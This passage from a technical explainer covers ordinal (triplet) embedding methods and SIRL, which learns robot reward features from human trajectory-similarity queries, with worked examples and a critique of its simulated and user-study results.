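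*Stochastic triplet embedding* (STE), which van der Maaten and Weinberger (2012), in *Stochastic Triplet Embedding*, introduced, uses

$$p_{ijk} = \frac{e^{-\delta_{ij}}}{e^{-\delta_{ij}} + e^{-\delta_{ik}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\delta_{ij} - \delta_{ik}}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with each item's negative squared distance from the anchor in place of its reward. The item closer to the anchor, j or k, is more likely to be judged more similar to it.

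*Soft ordinal embedding* (SOE), which Terada and von Luxburg introduced in 2014, has no probabilities. It uses a *hinge loss*, which is zero once the answer holds by a margin and grows steadily as the answer fails by more:

$$\ell_{ijk} = \max\big(0,\; 1 + \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert - \lVert x_i - x_k \rVert\big)$$

The 1 in this loss is the margin. Without it, putting every item at the same point would give a loss of zero. Some versions square the loss.

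Suppose three items lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and the answer is that the item at 0 is closer to the item at 1 than to the item at 2. The squared distances from the anchor are 1 and 4. STE gives this answer a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻³) = 0.95, and the crowd kernel with μ = 0.1 gives it 4.1/5.2 = 0.79. The hinge loss, which here uses unsquared distances, is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The table repeats the calculation after shrinking or stretching the map, ignoring the crowd kernel's rule that items stay at distance 1 from the origin.

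| Positions | STE probability | Crowd kernel probability (μ = 0.1) | SOE loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 4 | over 0.9999 | 0.80 | 0 |

Enlarging the map can thus push STE's probabilities closer to 0 or 1, while the crowd kernel's barely change. The two models also give different probabilities for distant items. If j is 10 units from the anchor and k is 11, the squared distances differ by 21, and STE gives a probability of almost 1 that j is judged closer. The crowd kernel gives 0.55, which seems closer to how a person would answer when both trips are very different from the anchor and one is only slightly less so.

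The choice of model also affects how hard one careless answer pulls on the map. Suppose the items are at 0, 1 and 10 and someone answers that 0 is closer to 10. The negative log-probability of that answer is 99 under STE and 4.5 under the crowd kernel, and the hinge loss is 10. To reduce this sensitivity, van der Maaten and Weinberger also proposed t-STE, which replaces e^(−δ) with a function that falls more slowly:

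$$\left(1 + \frac{\delta}{\alpha}\right)^{-(\alpha+1)/2}$$

With α = 1 this is 1/(1 + δ), and the probability becomes (1 + δ_ik)/(2 + δ_ij + δ_ik), which is the crowd kernel with μ = 1. Wilber (2015) proved this equivalence in *Learning Concept Embeddings* for the common case of a two-dimensional map.

### Fitting the positions

The fitting procedure starts with random positions, computes the loss over all answers, and moves every point a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose trips A, B and C start at 0, 2 and 1, and the only answer is that A is closer to B than to C. STE gives this answer a probability of 0.05. A step of gradient descent with step size 0.1 moves A to 0.19, B to 1.62 and C to 1.19, which raises the probability to 0.26. After two more steps, the trips are at 0.26, 1.28 and 1.46, so A is now closer to B than to C, and the probability is 0.59. With thousands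 of answers, each step moves a point by the sum of the changes from every answer that includes it.

The loss is not convex in the positions, so the procedure could stop at a *local optimum*, a map that no small change improves although a better one exists. Published findings differ on how often this happens. Anderton, Pavlu and Aslam (2018), in *Revealing the Basis*, found that such methods often missed the best map even when every answer was correct and the dimension was right. In the maps these methods produced instead, the order of items by distance was almost random.

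In *Insights into Ordinal Embedding Algorithms*, Vankadara, Lohaus and colleagues (2023) compared ten algorithms on simulated triplets. Simple methods that adjust the positions directly consistently beat more elaborate ones, including neural networks and methods that first place a few landmark items. Their explanation is that many of the direct methods do not suffer from local optima. Because their comparison was broader, local optima are probably less of a danger than Anderton and colleagues thought, and fitting the same answers from several random starts is an easy way to check.

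Simulated answers follow a rule that the experimenter chose, so the results might not carry over to people. *Synthesis and Perceptual Scaling of High Resolution Naturalistic Images Using Stable Diffusion* (2024) later compared the algorithms on human judgments of generated image series, such as pictures of a fish or a bell tower that change gradually. It fitted each algorithm to all participants but one and tested it on the one left out. SOE and t-STE both predicted the missing answers better than an older method designed to place stimuli along a single scale. SOE also gave the most stable positions. The comparison covered only one kind of stimulus, and an easy one, since each series varies mainly in one way.

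Tamuz and colleagues tested whether a map built only from triplet answers contains features that nobody had named. They trained a linear classifier on the items' positions in the map and tested it on held-out items.

| Items | Feature | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | Striped or not | 0.0% |
| Neckties | Multicolored or plain | 0.5% |
| Letters | Vowel or consonant | 4.0% |
| Floor tiles | Ornate or not | 4.1% |
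| Letters | Short or tall | 5.3% |

Vowels ended up on one side of the map, even though the workers saw only pictures of letters and the algorithm received only item numbers. A letter's shape doesn't show whether it is a vowel, so the separation must have come from what the workers knew about letters. However, the researchers chose unambiguous items for these tests, leaving out y, for example. The classifier got only one of the other 25 letters wrong, classifying c as a vowel.

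### Choosing the next question

For 100 items there are 485,100 possible triplets, because each of the 100 anchors can be combined with 4,851 pairs of other items. Collecting answers to all of them is impractical, and some provide much more information than others.

Tamuz and colleagues choose questions by *information gain*. After an initial round of random questions, their algorithm fits a map and then considers each item a in turn. It treats the positions of all the other items as known and pretends that a must sit at one of them. From the earlier answers about a, it computes a probability τ for each candidate position. For a possible question, "is a more like b or c?", it predicts the probability p of the answer b, and works out what the candidate probabilities would become after each answer. If H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, the gain is

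$$H(\tau) - p\,H(\tau_b) - (1 - p)\,H(\tau_c)$$

where τ_b and τ_c are the updated probabilities after the answers b and c. The algorithm asks the question with the largest gain among a random sample of pairs.

Information gain avoids questions whose answers would not change the candidate probabilities. Picking the question whose answer is hardest to predict would be simpler, but it can waste effort on such questions. If b and c are equally far from a, for example, either answer is equally likely however well the map is known. Suppose instead that a has two equally likely positions, which is one bit of uncertainty, and that the true answer differs between them. An answer that is right 95% of the time then provides 0.71 bits, and one that is right 79% of the time provides 0.26.

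The probability model therefore affects which questions look useful. Tamuz and colleagues give the example of someone whose hair is either 10 or 11 cm long. Under the crowd kernel with μ = 0.1, the expected information gain is 0.59 bits from comparing this person with people whose hair is 10 and 11 cm long, but under 0.01 bits from comparing them with a bald person and someone with 21 cm hair. STE ranks these questions the other way round, because the squared distances in the second comparison differ by 21, which makes the answer virtually certain under the model. A real person could hardly answer that second question. The researchers found the same problem with a logistic model closely related to STE, which fitted the answers well but chose poor questions.

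They measured the saving on a mixture of 75 ties, 75 tiles and 75 flags, using a version of Twenty Questions in which the system had to find a secret item after 20 answers. With 10 random and 12 chosen questions per item, the system did as well as with 35 random ones. Over 225 items that saves 2,925 questions, or about two hours of work at the workers' average pace of 50 answers in two minutes. The researchers did not expect choosing questions to help much with very few answers or very many.

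A mixture of three kinds of item is a favorable case for the algorithm. If one kind is ties, only 11% of random questions about a tie compare it with two other ties, while 45% compare it with two items that aren't ties. Questions with no other tie reveal little about what kind of tie it is, so the algorithm can stop asking them once it has found the three groups.

Lohaus, Hennig and von Luxburg (2019), in *Uncertainty Estimates for Ordinal Embeddings*, found little benefit from active selection. They started with 2,000 random triplets and repeatedly added the 1,000 whose answers were most uncertain under their model, up to 10,000. On 200 items from a satellite image dataset, the resulting map predicted unseen triplets somewhat better than one built from random questions, but classification and clustering based on the map did not improve. Their rule favors questions with answers near 50%,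 so it is vulnerable to the coin-toss problem, though an approximation of information gain also did not give competitive results in their tests. They advise practitioners to ask as many random questions as possible.

Simulations in *Active metric learning and classification using similarity queries* (2022) were more encouraging. Each question asked which of several items was nearest to a reference, so one answer implied several triplets. With 20 items in two or five dimensions, information-based selection gave significantly better maps than random selection for every question size tried. For reward learning, active selection seems worth trying after random questions work, though it would probably reduce the number of questions only modestly. The gain is most likely when the behaviors fall into distinct groups.

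### How many answers are enough

The number of answers a learner needs to place n items in d dimensions grows like d·n·log n. If d perpendicular rulers run through the items, the learner can find where a new item falls on one ruler by asking whether it is closer to one mark or another, halving the remaining stretch each time. This takes about log₂ n questions per ruler, or about d·n·log₂ n for all n items on all d rulers. Anderton and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea that finds approximate rulers among the items, though it assumes that every answer is correct. They also cite an earlier proof that every method needs at least this order of questions, even if it chooses each one based on previous answers.

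Random questions with noisy answers follow the same growth rate. Jain, Jamieson and Nowak (2016), in *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding*, assume that the learner draws m triplets uniformly at random and that each answer is independently right with some probability above one half. They compare the fitted map with the true one by their average loss on new questions. With the logistic loss, the fitted map's loss exceeds the true map's by at most

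$$8\gamma\sqrt{\frac{18\,d\,n\log n}{m}} + \gamma\sqrt{\frac{288\log(2/\eta)}{m}}$$

with probability at least 1 − η. Here γ is a limit on the squared distance of any item from the center of the map. If m grows in proportion to d·n·log n, the first term stays constant.

For 100 items in four dimensions, d·n·log n is about 1,800 with natural logarithms, which is less than 0.4% of the possible triplets. Increasing the number of items to 200 multiplies d·n·log n by 2.3 and the number of possible triplets by eight. Doubling the dimension doubles d·n·log n.

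The theorem establishes how the number of answers needed grows, but the constant has to come from experiments, so it would be a mistake to read 1,800 as a budget. With γ = 1 and 1,800 answers, the first term of the bound is about 34. The loss on any question is at most ln(1 + e⁴), or about 4, because the squared distances between items within distance 1 of the center are at most 4. Guessing at random has a loss of 0.69. Getting the first term down to 0.1 would take about 212 million answers, more than 400 for every possible triplet.

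In Vankadara and colleagues' simulations, the error dropped sharply as the number of answers rose from 0.5 to 1 times d·n·log n, or from 900 to 1,800 answers in the example. Other work has used more answers. The mixed set of ties, tiles and flags had 35 random questions per item, which is about 2.2 times d·n·log n with the three dimensions that Tamuz and colleagues typically used. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) collected 2,500 answers for 46 items in two dimensions, which is about seven times d·n·log n with natural logarithms and five times with logarithms to base 2. In Lohaus and colleagues' noiseless simulations of 50 points in two dimensions, the uncertainty estimates leveled off at roughly ten times d·n·log n.

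For 100 trips and four features, this suggests between 2,000 and 18,000 answers, which would take between 80 minutes and 12 hours at the pace of Tamuz and colleagues' workers. Those workers compared pictures of ties, and watching clips of a robot would take longer.

### What the answers leave open

Shifting, rotating, reflecting or evenly enlarging a map multiplies every distance by the same factor, so every comparison between two distances comes out as before. Triplets therefore can't determine the map's position, orientation or overall scale. At most, they determine the map up to a combination of these changes, called a *similarity transformation*, f(x) = λRx + b, where λ is a positive number, R is a rotation or reflection, and b is a shift.

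With few items, triplet answers don't determine relative distances. Trips at 0, 1 and 3 on a line produce the same correct answers as trips at 0, 0.2 and 3, because in both cases the middle trip is closer to the first. Adding trips narrows the range of positions that fit the answers. Arias-Castro proved that if the learner has all triplets and the items fill a connected region more and more densely, every map that satisfies the answers approaches the true one, up to a similarity transformation.

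Noise in the answers helps recover the scale of the distances. If the learner knows the rule that turns distances into probabilities, as STE assumes, then the frequency of each answer reveals the size of the difference between two squared distances as well as its sign. Jain and colleagues prove that, with more than d + 2 items, these differences determine all the distances, including the overall scale. Adding the same number to every squared distance would leave the differences unchanged, but the new distances would not fit in the same space. For example, if items are at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, adding 1 to each squared distance puts the first three at distances √2, √2 and √5, which form a triangle, so the items no longer fit on a line. The result depends on knowing the true noise rule, which nobody knows for human answers.

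Triplet answers never determine a map's orientation. In *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling*, Coda and Arias-Castro (2026) studied maps on a sphere of radius 1, which are common because many neural networks scale their outputs to length 1. The sphere fixes the map's position and scale, and as the number of items grows, the answers determine everything else except a rotation or reflection.

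As a result, a single axis of the map need not correspond to a single feature. Take the two trips from the introduction, with features (height, laptop distance) of (1, 3) for trip A and (3, 2) for trip B. Turning the map by 45° gives

| | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|
| Trip A | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| Trip B | 3.54 | −0.71 |

The distance between the trips is still √5. The first axis now combines height and laptop distance equally, and the second measures the difference between them.

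Rotating the map doesn't change which weighted-sum rewards can be expressed, because the weights can rotate with it. The person who likes the cup low, with weights (−0.5, 1), has weights (0.35, 1.06) in the new coordinates, and trips A and B still earn 2.5 and 0.5. But a person who cares only about the laptop has weights (0, 1) on the original features and (0.71, 0.71) on the new ones, so a method that looks for rewards with many zero weights loses its advantage. A designer also can't make the robot ignore height by deleting one of the new coordinates.

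Extra information can restore the meaning of a direction. In Tamuz and colleagues' test, the classifier used the labels "striped" and "not striped" to learn which direction in the map corresponded to stripes. Restricting the coordinates can also help. SPoSE, a method for human odd-one-out judgments, requires coordinates that are never negative and mostly zero. Turning the map usually breaks this rule, as it does for trip B above, so far fewer orientations are possible. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) used SPoSE to obtain interpretable dimensions from human judgments, and ordinary ordinal embedding to make language models' judgments comparable with them.

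Comparing two maps requires turning and rescaling one to match the other as closely as possible, a procedure called Procrustes analysis. Lohaus and colleagues used it to measure how certain a map is. They fitted a map to each of 20 random subsets containing 40% of the triplets, aligned the maps, and looked at how much each distance varied.

### Choosing the dimension

The learner must also choose how many dimensions the map has. The training loss is a poor guide, because extra dimensions let the map fit mistakes in the answers. Lohaus and colleagues tested different numbers of dimensions on 50 images of the digits 6 and 8 that they had reduced to three dimensions. The loss kept falling beyond three, but maps fitted to subsets of the data varied least at three. Maps with too few dimensions vary more because they can't satisfy all the answers at once, and maps with too many vary more because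 the points have too much freedom to move.

Estimating the dimension directly from comparisons is harder. Anderton and colleagues' algorithm stops adding rulers once a new one appears to be a mixture of the old ones. With 1,000 points, it found the exact dimension of some simple one- and two-dimensional shapes, but it estimated between 4.5 and 5.5 for 20-dimensional data. They prove that it never overestimates, and that its estimate approaches the true dimension as the points become denser.

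The cost of choosing too few dimensions can be severe, as Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and Luo (2026), in *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch*, proved. They measure the share of the given triplets that a map satisfies. Placing items at random on a line satisfies half of them on average, so 50% is the score of a map that ignores the answers. Their theorem holds for every true dimension D of at least 240 and every ε > 0, when the number of items is large enough that D is small compared with √n. It states that there is a set of triplets with two properties:

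1. Some map in D dimensions satisfies all of them.
2. No map with c·D dimensions or fewer satisfies more than a fraction ½ + ε, where c is a constant below 1 that depends on ε but not on D.

The proof uses D·n/240 random triplets, with each answer chosen by a coin toss. So few random answers rarely contradict one another in a cycle, such as d(A, B) < d(A, C) < d(B, C) < d(A, B), and a map with D dimensions can satisfy them all. A map with far fewer dimensions has too few coordinates to fit that many random answers, so it does little better than chance. In the proof, the critical c is proportional to ε².

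That construction limits what the theorem implies about human answers. Because the answers are coin tosses, even the D-dimensional map that fits all of them would predict new answers no better than chance. The theorem is about how much a map can fit. People's answers about coffee trips presumably reflect a few stable features, which a map with a few dimensions can capture.

The decline was more gradual in the same paper's experiments with structured data. The researchers placed 1,000 points at random on a sphere in 128 to 1,024 dimensions, labeled a million triplets by the true distances, and fitted maps with fewer dimensions. With about 5% of the true dimensions, accuracy was roughly 72%. They also cite tests of six text encoders on 26 tasks, in which randomly dropping up to half of the dimensions reduced performance by less than 10%. Performance fell rapidly only after about 90% of the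 dimensions were removed.

A second theorem concerns computation and applies when some answers are wrong. It assumes the *Unique Games Conjecture*, an unproved claim that certain problems are hard to solve even approximately. If the conjecture holds, then for every ε > 0 it is NP-hard to distinguish sets of triplets where some map satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε from sets where no map satisfies more than ½ + ε. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee satisfying more than about 50% of the triplets on every input, even if nearly all the answers fit on a line and the algorithm can use more dimensions.

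The proof starts from the problem of ranking players so that the ranking agrees with as many match results as possible. It adds an item, S, and turns each result "u beat v" into the triplet "S is closer to u than to v". Sorting the players by their distance from S gives a ranking, so a good map would solve the ranking problem. Earlier work had shown that this problem is hard to approximate in this sense.

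The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every input, so it doesn't conflict with the good results of simple methods in Vankadara and colleagues' comparison. Their triplets came from real points in space with random noise, while the hard inputs all share one anchor and contain carefully arranged contradictions. A low score on a particular set of answers could mean that people's judgments don't fit in any space, or that the algorithm failed to find the space in which they do.

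### Placing an item that nobody compared

All the methods above store a separate position for each item. For 100 trips in four dimensions, the algorithm learns 400 numbers, but it has no input from which to compute a position for trip 101. In the system Tamuz and colleagues describe, the computer identifies objects only by number, and only the workers see the images.

Adding an item therefore requires asking people about it. The existing items serve as landmarks, and each answer "closer to b than to c" restricts the new item to one side of the boundary halfway between b and c. Coda and Arias-Castro proved that, on a sphere in three or more dimensions, the answers narrow the item's position to a single point as more landmarks are added within any small patch, while on a circle the landmarks have to cover at least half of it. Tamuz and colleagues put the cost at about 15 cents per new object.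 That is cheap for a shop that gets a few new ties a week, but a robot that compares thousands of candidate trips before each movement can't ask people about every one.

An encoder solves this by computing the position from a description of the item. The learner replaces x_i with φ(ξ_i), where ξ_i is the recorded trip, and keeps the same loss:

$$\min_\phi \sum_{(i,j,k)} -\log p\big(\phi(\xi_i), \phi(\xi_j), \phi(\xi_k)\big)$$

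Each answer now adjusts the encoder's parameters, which all trips share, so the encoder can assign a position even to a trip that nobody has compared. Plain embedding is the special case in which each item is described only by its index number. The triplet loss that *SIRL* applies to trajectories is a hinge loss from the same family as SOE's.

The count of d·n·log n answers doesn't carry over to an encoder, because the unknowns are the network's parameters instead of n positions. An encoder may need fewer answers if trips with similar descriptions really are similar, and more if training has to find which parts of 2,037 numbers matter. An encoder is also limited to its input. A plain map could separate vowels from consonants because the workers knew the difference. An encoder that receives only the shapes of letters could memorize which of the 26 are vowels, but the shape of a letter from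 an unfamiliar alphabet wouldn't show whether it is a vowel. An encoder can also use a spurious cue in its input, which a plain map can't do because it takes no input.

Two-stage training tries to combine these advantages. People have answered 1.46 million similarity questions about the THINGS image collection, only 0.14% of those possible. If a network processes images in small batches, few of the answered triplets fall entirely within a batch, so training is inefficient. *Towards Learning Image Similarity from General Triplet Labels* (Dondera, 2024) therefore first trains several models that receive only image numbers and can process many more triplets at a time. A second network, which reads the images themselves, then learns from the combined output of these models. For football data, *Active Learning of Ordinal Embeddings* (2022) first trains a network to approximate a similarity measure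 that a computer can calculate. It then fine-tunes the network on people's answers to questions with nine items each, so even the first human answers refine an embedding that is already reasonable.

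## Learning reward features from trajectory similarity queries

*SIRL* (Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning) trains such an encoder on robot trajectories and then builds reward models on top of it. A person watches three trajectories at a time and picks the two most alike, and SIRL trains the encoder φ on these answers. The robot then asks preference queries and learns a reward function whose only input is φ(ξ). Bobu and colleagues separate the two steps because which trajectories are alike doesn't depend on which one the person wants.

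Suppose the robot carries the cup low along the window side of the table on one trip, low along the wall side on another, and high along the window side on a third. Someone who pays attention to height but not to the side of the table pairs the two low trips, whether they like the cup low or high, so similarity answers from people with different preferences can be pooled. If the robot instead asked two people with opposite height preferences to choose between a low trip and a high one, their answers would conflict, and a reward model trained on both sets could satisfy neither person.

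The query works only because there is a low trip on each side of the table. If every low trip ran along the window, either height or side could explain the similarity answers equally well, as with the preference answers in the earlier example.

### The two losses

Each answer records the two trajectories the person paired, P₁ and P₂, and the odd one out, N. The distance between two trajectories is the squared distance between their encodings, d(ξ₁, ξ₂) = ‖φ(ξ₁) − φ(ξ₂)‖². The *triplet loss* requires an anchor A to be closer to a partner P than to N by at least a margin α:

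$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{trip}}(A, P, N) = \max\big(d(A, P) - d(A, N) + \alpha,\; 0\big)$$

Neither of the paired trajectories is special, so SIRL uses each in turn as the anchor and adds up the results over all answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}(\phi) = \sum_i \Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{trip}}(P_1^i, P_2^i, N^i) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{trip}}(P_2^i, P_1^i, N^i)\Big]$$

Suppose an encoder with a single output maps the paired trajectories to 0 and 1 and the odd one out to 1.5, and the margin is 0.5. With the trajectory at 0 as the anchor, the squared distances to its partner and to the odd one out are 1 and 2.25, so the loss term is max(1 − 2.25 + 0.5, 0) = 0. With the trajectory at 1 as the anchor, the squared distances are 1 and 0.25, so the term is 1 − 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.25. A loss that used only the first anchor would be zero, even though the trajectory at 1 is closer to the odd one out than to its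 partner.

If gradient descent could move the three points directly, one step of size 0.1 would take them to 0.2, 0.7 and 1.6. The squared distances from 0.7 would then be 0.25 to the partner and 0.81 to the odd one out, and both terms would be 0. In practice, gradient descent adjusts the encoder's weights, so each answer also moves the points for trajectories the person never saw.

To learn a reward, the robot shows pairs of trajectories and records which one the person prefers. Write ξᵢ⁺ for the trajectory the person chose in query i and ξᵢ⁻ for the other one. The loss is the usual cross-entropy under the Bradley-Terry model, with rewards computed from the encodings:

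$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(\theta) = \sum_i \ln\Big(1 + e^{\,R_\theta(\phi(\xi_i^-)) \,-\, R_\theta(\phi(\xi_i^+))}\Big)$$

The reward model R_θ is a neural network with two hidden layers, so unlike a weighted sum, it can also learn rewards that bend or level off. The encoder is *frozen*, meaning its weights stay fixed while R_θ trains.

### Tests with simulated people

Bobu and colleagues tested SIRL in two simulated environments.

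| | GridRobot | JacoRobot |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | 5 × 5 grid with two obstacles and a laptop | Seven-joint arm over a table, with a laptop and a person |
| Trajectory | 9 states | 21 states of 97 numbers each |
| Input to the encoder | 19 numbers | 2,037 numbers |
| True features | Distance to each of the three objects; size of the final angle | Height above the table; uprightness; horizontal distance to the laptop; distance to the person, counted as closer in front than at the side |

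If each step in GridRobot moves the robot one square up or across, there are 70 eight-step paths from one corner to the opposite one, and with seven possible angles for each path, that gives 490 trajectories. JacoRobot's trajectories are continuous, so the researchers generated them by computing the shortest path between each of 10,000 random pairs of endpoints and bending each path at up to three random points. The JacoRobot encoder has more than three million weights.

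The simulated person answered a similarity query by computing the four true features of each trajectory and pairing the two trajectories whose features were closest. For preference queries, the simulated person chose the trajectory with the higher reward, a weighted sum of the same four features. The assumptions behind similarity queries were therefore true by construction, and the answers contained no mistakes. These experiments can show that a network is able to recover four features from such answers, but not that real people judge similarity by the features they care about.

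SIRL competed with four other ways to obtain an encoder:

- *VAE*, a variational autoencoder, learns to rebuild its input from a short code and uses no human answers.
- *SinglePref* learns from the preferences of one imaginary person who gives all four features equal weight.
- *MultiPref* learns from the preferences of 10 or 50 simulated people at once, with a separate reward for each person on top of shared layers.
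- *Random* is an encoder with random weights and no training.

SIRL, SinglePref and MultiPref each received the same number of queries for training the encoder, from 100 to 1,000. A similarity query would probably take more effort to answer than a preference query, because a person has to watch three trajectories instead of two, but its answer can also convey a little more information.

*Feature prediction error* measures how much relevant information the encoder kept. The researchers froze the encoder, fitted a linear regression from its output to the four true features on 80% of a set of trajectories, and computed the mean squared error on the rest. This resembles the error term in the score for representations that Bobu, Peng and colleagues proposed in 2024. The measure does not penalize an encoder for rotating the features or for keeping irrelevant information alongside them.

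*Test preference accuracy* measures whether the encoder helps with new rewards. The researchers drew 20 random reward functions, trained a reward model for each on 10 to 190 preference queries, and counted how many held-out preferences each model predicted correctly.

With 1,000 similarity queries, SIRL beat every alternative on both measures in both environments. In GridRobot, 100 queries worked about as well as 1,000 for predicting preferences. In JacoRobot, an encoder trained from scratch on 100 queries gave random performance, and because the encoder was frozen, training the reward network could not correct it. SIRL began to outperform the alternatives there with 500 and 1,000 queries.

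Pretraining the encoder as a VAE before training it on similarity answers helped in GridRobot but hurt in JacoRobot. The researchers suspect that reconstructing 2,037 correlated values teaches an encoder little about the four that matter. A robot designer therefore can't rely on unlabeled data to reduce the number of queries.

The tests provide limited evidence about spurious cues. The held-out preferences came from the same collection of trajectories as the training data, so a cue that correlated with a true feature in training would also have correlated with it in testing. The tests also did not include training a robot to maximize the learned rewards, the stage at which Tien and colleagues' reward models failed despite high accuracy on held-out comparisons. The low feature prediction error is better evidence because it shows that the encoder captured the true features and not only something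 that predicted the same choices.

### Why an untrained encoder was hard to beat

The random encoder often did better than the encoders trained on preferences, which surprised the researchers. This is partly because they compared each method in its best configuration. SIRL worked best with a frozen encoder, but every other method worked best when the encoder kept training along with the reward network. A random encoder that keeps training is just a reward network learning from scratch. An encoder that does worse has given the network a starting point that it must unlearn from at most 190 answers.

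Training on one person's preferences can do this by merging trips that this person likes equally, such as the two bad trips in the earlier example, one over the laptop and one with a tilted cup. A random encoder usually keeps such trips apart. For example, an encoder with outputs 0.3 × nearness − 0.8 × tilt and 0.5 × nearness + 0.6 × tilt gives (0.3, 0.5) for the trip over the laptop and (−0.8, 0.6) for the tilted one. Both features can be calculated from these two outputs.

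Training on many people should prevent this, because ten people with different weights need all four features between them. But with 1,000 queries in total, each of 10 people answers 100, and each of 50 people answers only 20. In GridRobot, the encoder trained on 10 people did better than those trained on one person or on 50, and the encoder trained on 50 had a higher feature prediction error than the random one.

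Bobu and colleagues also suspect that preference training picks up features that correlate with the answers without causing them. The experiments don't distinguish this from the loss of features in the example above, and both may have occurred.

The simulations don't compare the methods by total queries, including those used to train the encoder. The random encoder needed none, while SIRL's needed up to 1,000, or at most 50 for each of the 20 test rewards. That is reasonable if the alternative is hundreds of preference queries from each person. For a robot with one owner and one task, it might be better to use all the queries to learn that owner's preferences.

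### Ten participants and two features

The user study used the JacoRobot environment without the simulated person, which left height above the table and distance from the laptop as the features of interest. Ten people aged 20 to 28 took part, most with a technical background. The researchers explained the two features and gave examples of preferences someone might have, but did not yet assign any. Each participant practiced and then answered 100 similarity queries, with controls to rotate the view and replay the trajectories.

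Each participant then received a scenario that implied a preference. In one, smoke in the kitchen meant that the robot should stay high above the table. In another, the mug was also empty, so the robot should stay far from the table and close to the laptop. Participants answered 100 preference queries according to their scenario.

The researchers compared SIRL with the random encoder, which had been the strongest realistic alternative in simulation. SIRL's feature prediction error was half as large (p < 0.0001). They then measured test preference accuracy in three ways. For real preferences, they trained each reward model on 70 of a participant's answers and tested it on the other 30, averaging over 50 random splits.

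| Similarity answers that trained the encoder | Preferences to predict | F(1, 18) | p | Share of variation due to method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten participants | Each participant's own | 6.02 | 0.025 | 25% |
| The other nine participants | The held-out participant's own | 4.75 | 0.043 | 21% |
| All ten participants | Simulated, for ten rewards | 16.11 | < 0.001 | 47% |

SIRL had the higher average accuracy in all three. The F statistic compares the gap between two methods with the spread of scores within each method, so larger values are harder to explain by chance. The last column is F/(F + 18).

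The middle row matters most in practice because it shows that a new person who has answered no similarity queries still benefits from other people's answers. The accuracy was almost the same as when their own answers were included, which supports collecting similarity answers from a crowd. But all ten participants had heard the same explanation of the same two features, which would make their answers more alike than those of ten strangers. When Forsey-Smerek and colleagues let 12 people decide how the sharpness of a utensil should affect the robot's distance from a person, six had broadly the same preference and the other six had five different ones.

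The human results are weaker than the simulated ones, as the researchers acknowledge. A strict correction for three tests would require p < 0.017, and only the test with simulated preferences meets that threshold. However, the 18 degrees of freedom mean that the analysis treated the 20 scores as if they came from 20 different people, when each participant provided a score for both methods. Comparing each person's two scores might have given a clearer result.

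The random encoder is also a weak baseline in this study, because it didn't use the 1,000 similarity answers. The study shows that people's answers contain usable information about height and laptop distance. It doesn't show that 1,000 similarity answers are more useful than 1,000 additional preference answers, because no encoder was trained on additional preference answers.

Six participants had scenarios that involved both features, and SIRL did slightly better on their preferences. Bobu and colleagues take this as a hint that the encoder had partly merged the two features. A merged feature is less of a problem for people who care about both features than for people who care about only one.

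### What made the questions hard

Some participants found the flat screen misleading and judged similarity differently depending on the viewpoint. For example, if the camera looks down at the table at 45° and we ignore perspective, lifting the cup 10 cm shifts it up the screen as much as moving it 10 cm away from the camera. If the laptop is on the far side of the table, the viewer could therefore confuse the two features in the study. Participants could rotate the view, but doing so over 100 queries takes time, and the researchers call for better interfaces.

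Participants also struggled when the features conflicted, such as when one trajectory matched a second in height but a third in distance from the laptop. The answer then depends on how much weight the person gives each feature at that moment, which Tversky's and Nosofsky's experiments found can change. Preference queries have the same difficulty. Response times varied a lot between queries, so Bobu and colleagues suggest using them to estimate how much to trust each answer.

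Merker and colleagues reduced this difficulty for preference queries by telling people which feature to attend to. In their study, 12 people each answered ten queries per task, and the instruction improved the learned reward (F(1, 11) = 71.92, p < 0.001). Participants also found the questions easier and reported a lower workload. Some disliked the instruction, though, including one who preferred to balance the features and another who wasn't sure how much priority to give the named one. In simulation, when only one feature was in doubt, the learned reward improved over the first few such queries and then got worse, because the answers gave no information about how to balance that feature against the others. That problem would be smaller when training an encoder, since later preference queries determine the balance. But the instruction has to name the feature, whereas SIRL is meant for features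 that nobody has named.

SIRL proposes another solution, building the encoder in rounds and using the current version to choose the next queries. The robot could then show three trajectories that differ mainly along one direction of its encoding, without having a word for that direction. The questions would become easier to answer as the encoder improves. However, the robot might never deliberately vary a feature missing from the encoder, so it would still need to ask some random queries.

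Choosing queries well could also reduce the number needed, which ran to hundreds in JacoRobot even with perfect answers. For items with fixed positions, *Active Ordinal Querying for Tuplewise Similarity Learning* (2019) describes InfoTuple, which picks the query whose answer should reveal the most about the whole map. It beat random queries and Tamuz and colleagues' selection rule, and it did better still when each query showed more than three items. People answered these larger queries more consistently and didn't take excessively long. Nobody has shown that the advantage carries over to a trajectory encoder, and it may not, since active selection has had mixed results elsewhere.

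Sorting behaviors into classes produces far more triplets than similarity queries for the same effort. In *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors*, Mattson and Brown (2023) asked a person to sort images of robot swarms into classes of behavior, such as a swarm that gathers in a cluster. Any two members of a class form a pair, and any member of another class is the odd one out. If someone sorts 100 behaviors into five classes of 20, each behavior can be an anchor with 19 partners and 80 odd ones out, which makes 152,000 triplets, compared with 200 from 100 similarity queries.

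Sorting works if the behaviors fall into natural classes, but heights above a table vary continuously. If the boundary between "low" and "high" is 20 cm, sorting groups a trip at 21 cm with one at 60 cm and separates it from one at 19 cm.

The most serious limitation is that Bobu and colleagues told participants beforehand what the two features were and when they mattered. They write that this almost "engineered" the participants' internal representation. Because the features were already listed, the study did not test whether similarity answers can reveal a feature that neither the designer nor the user would have thought to name. Bobu and colleagues recommend a study with people who already live or work with a robot and have their own everyday uses for it.

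### Successors

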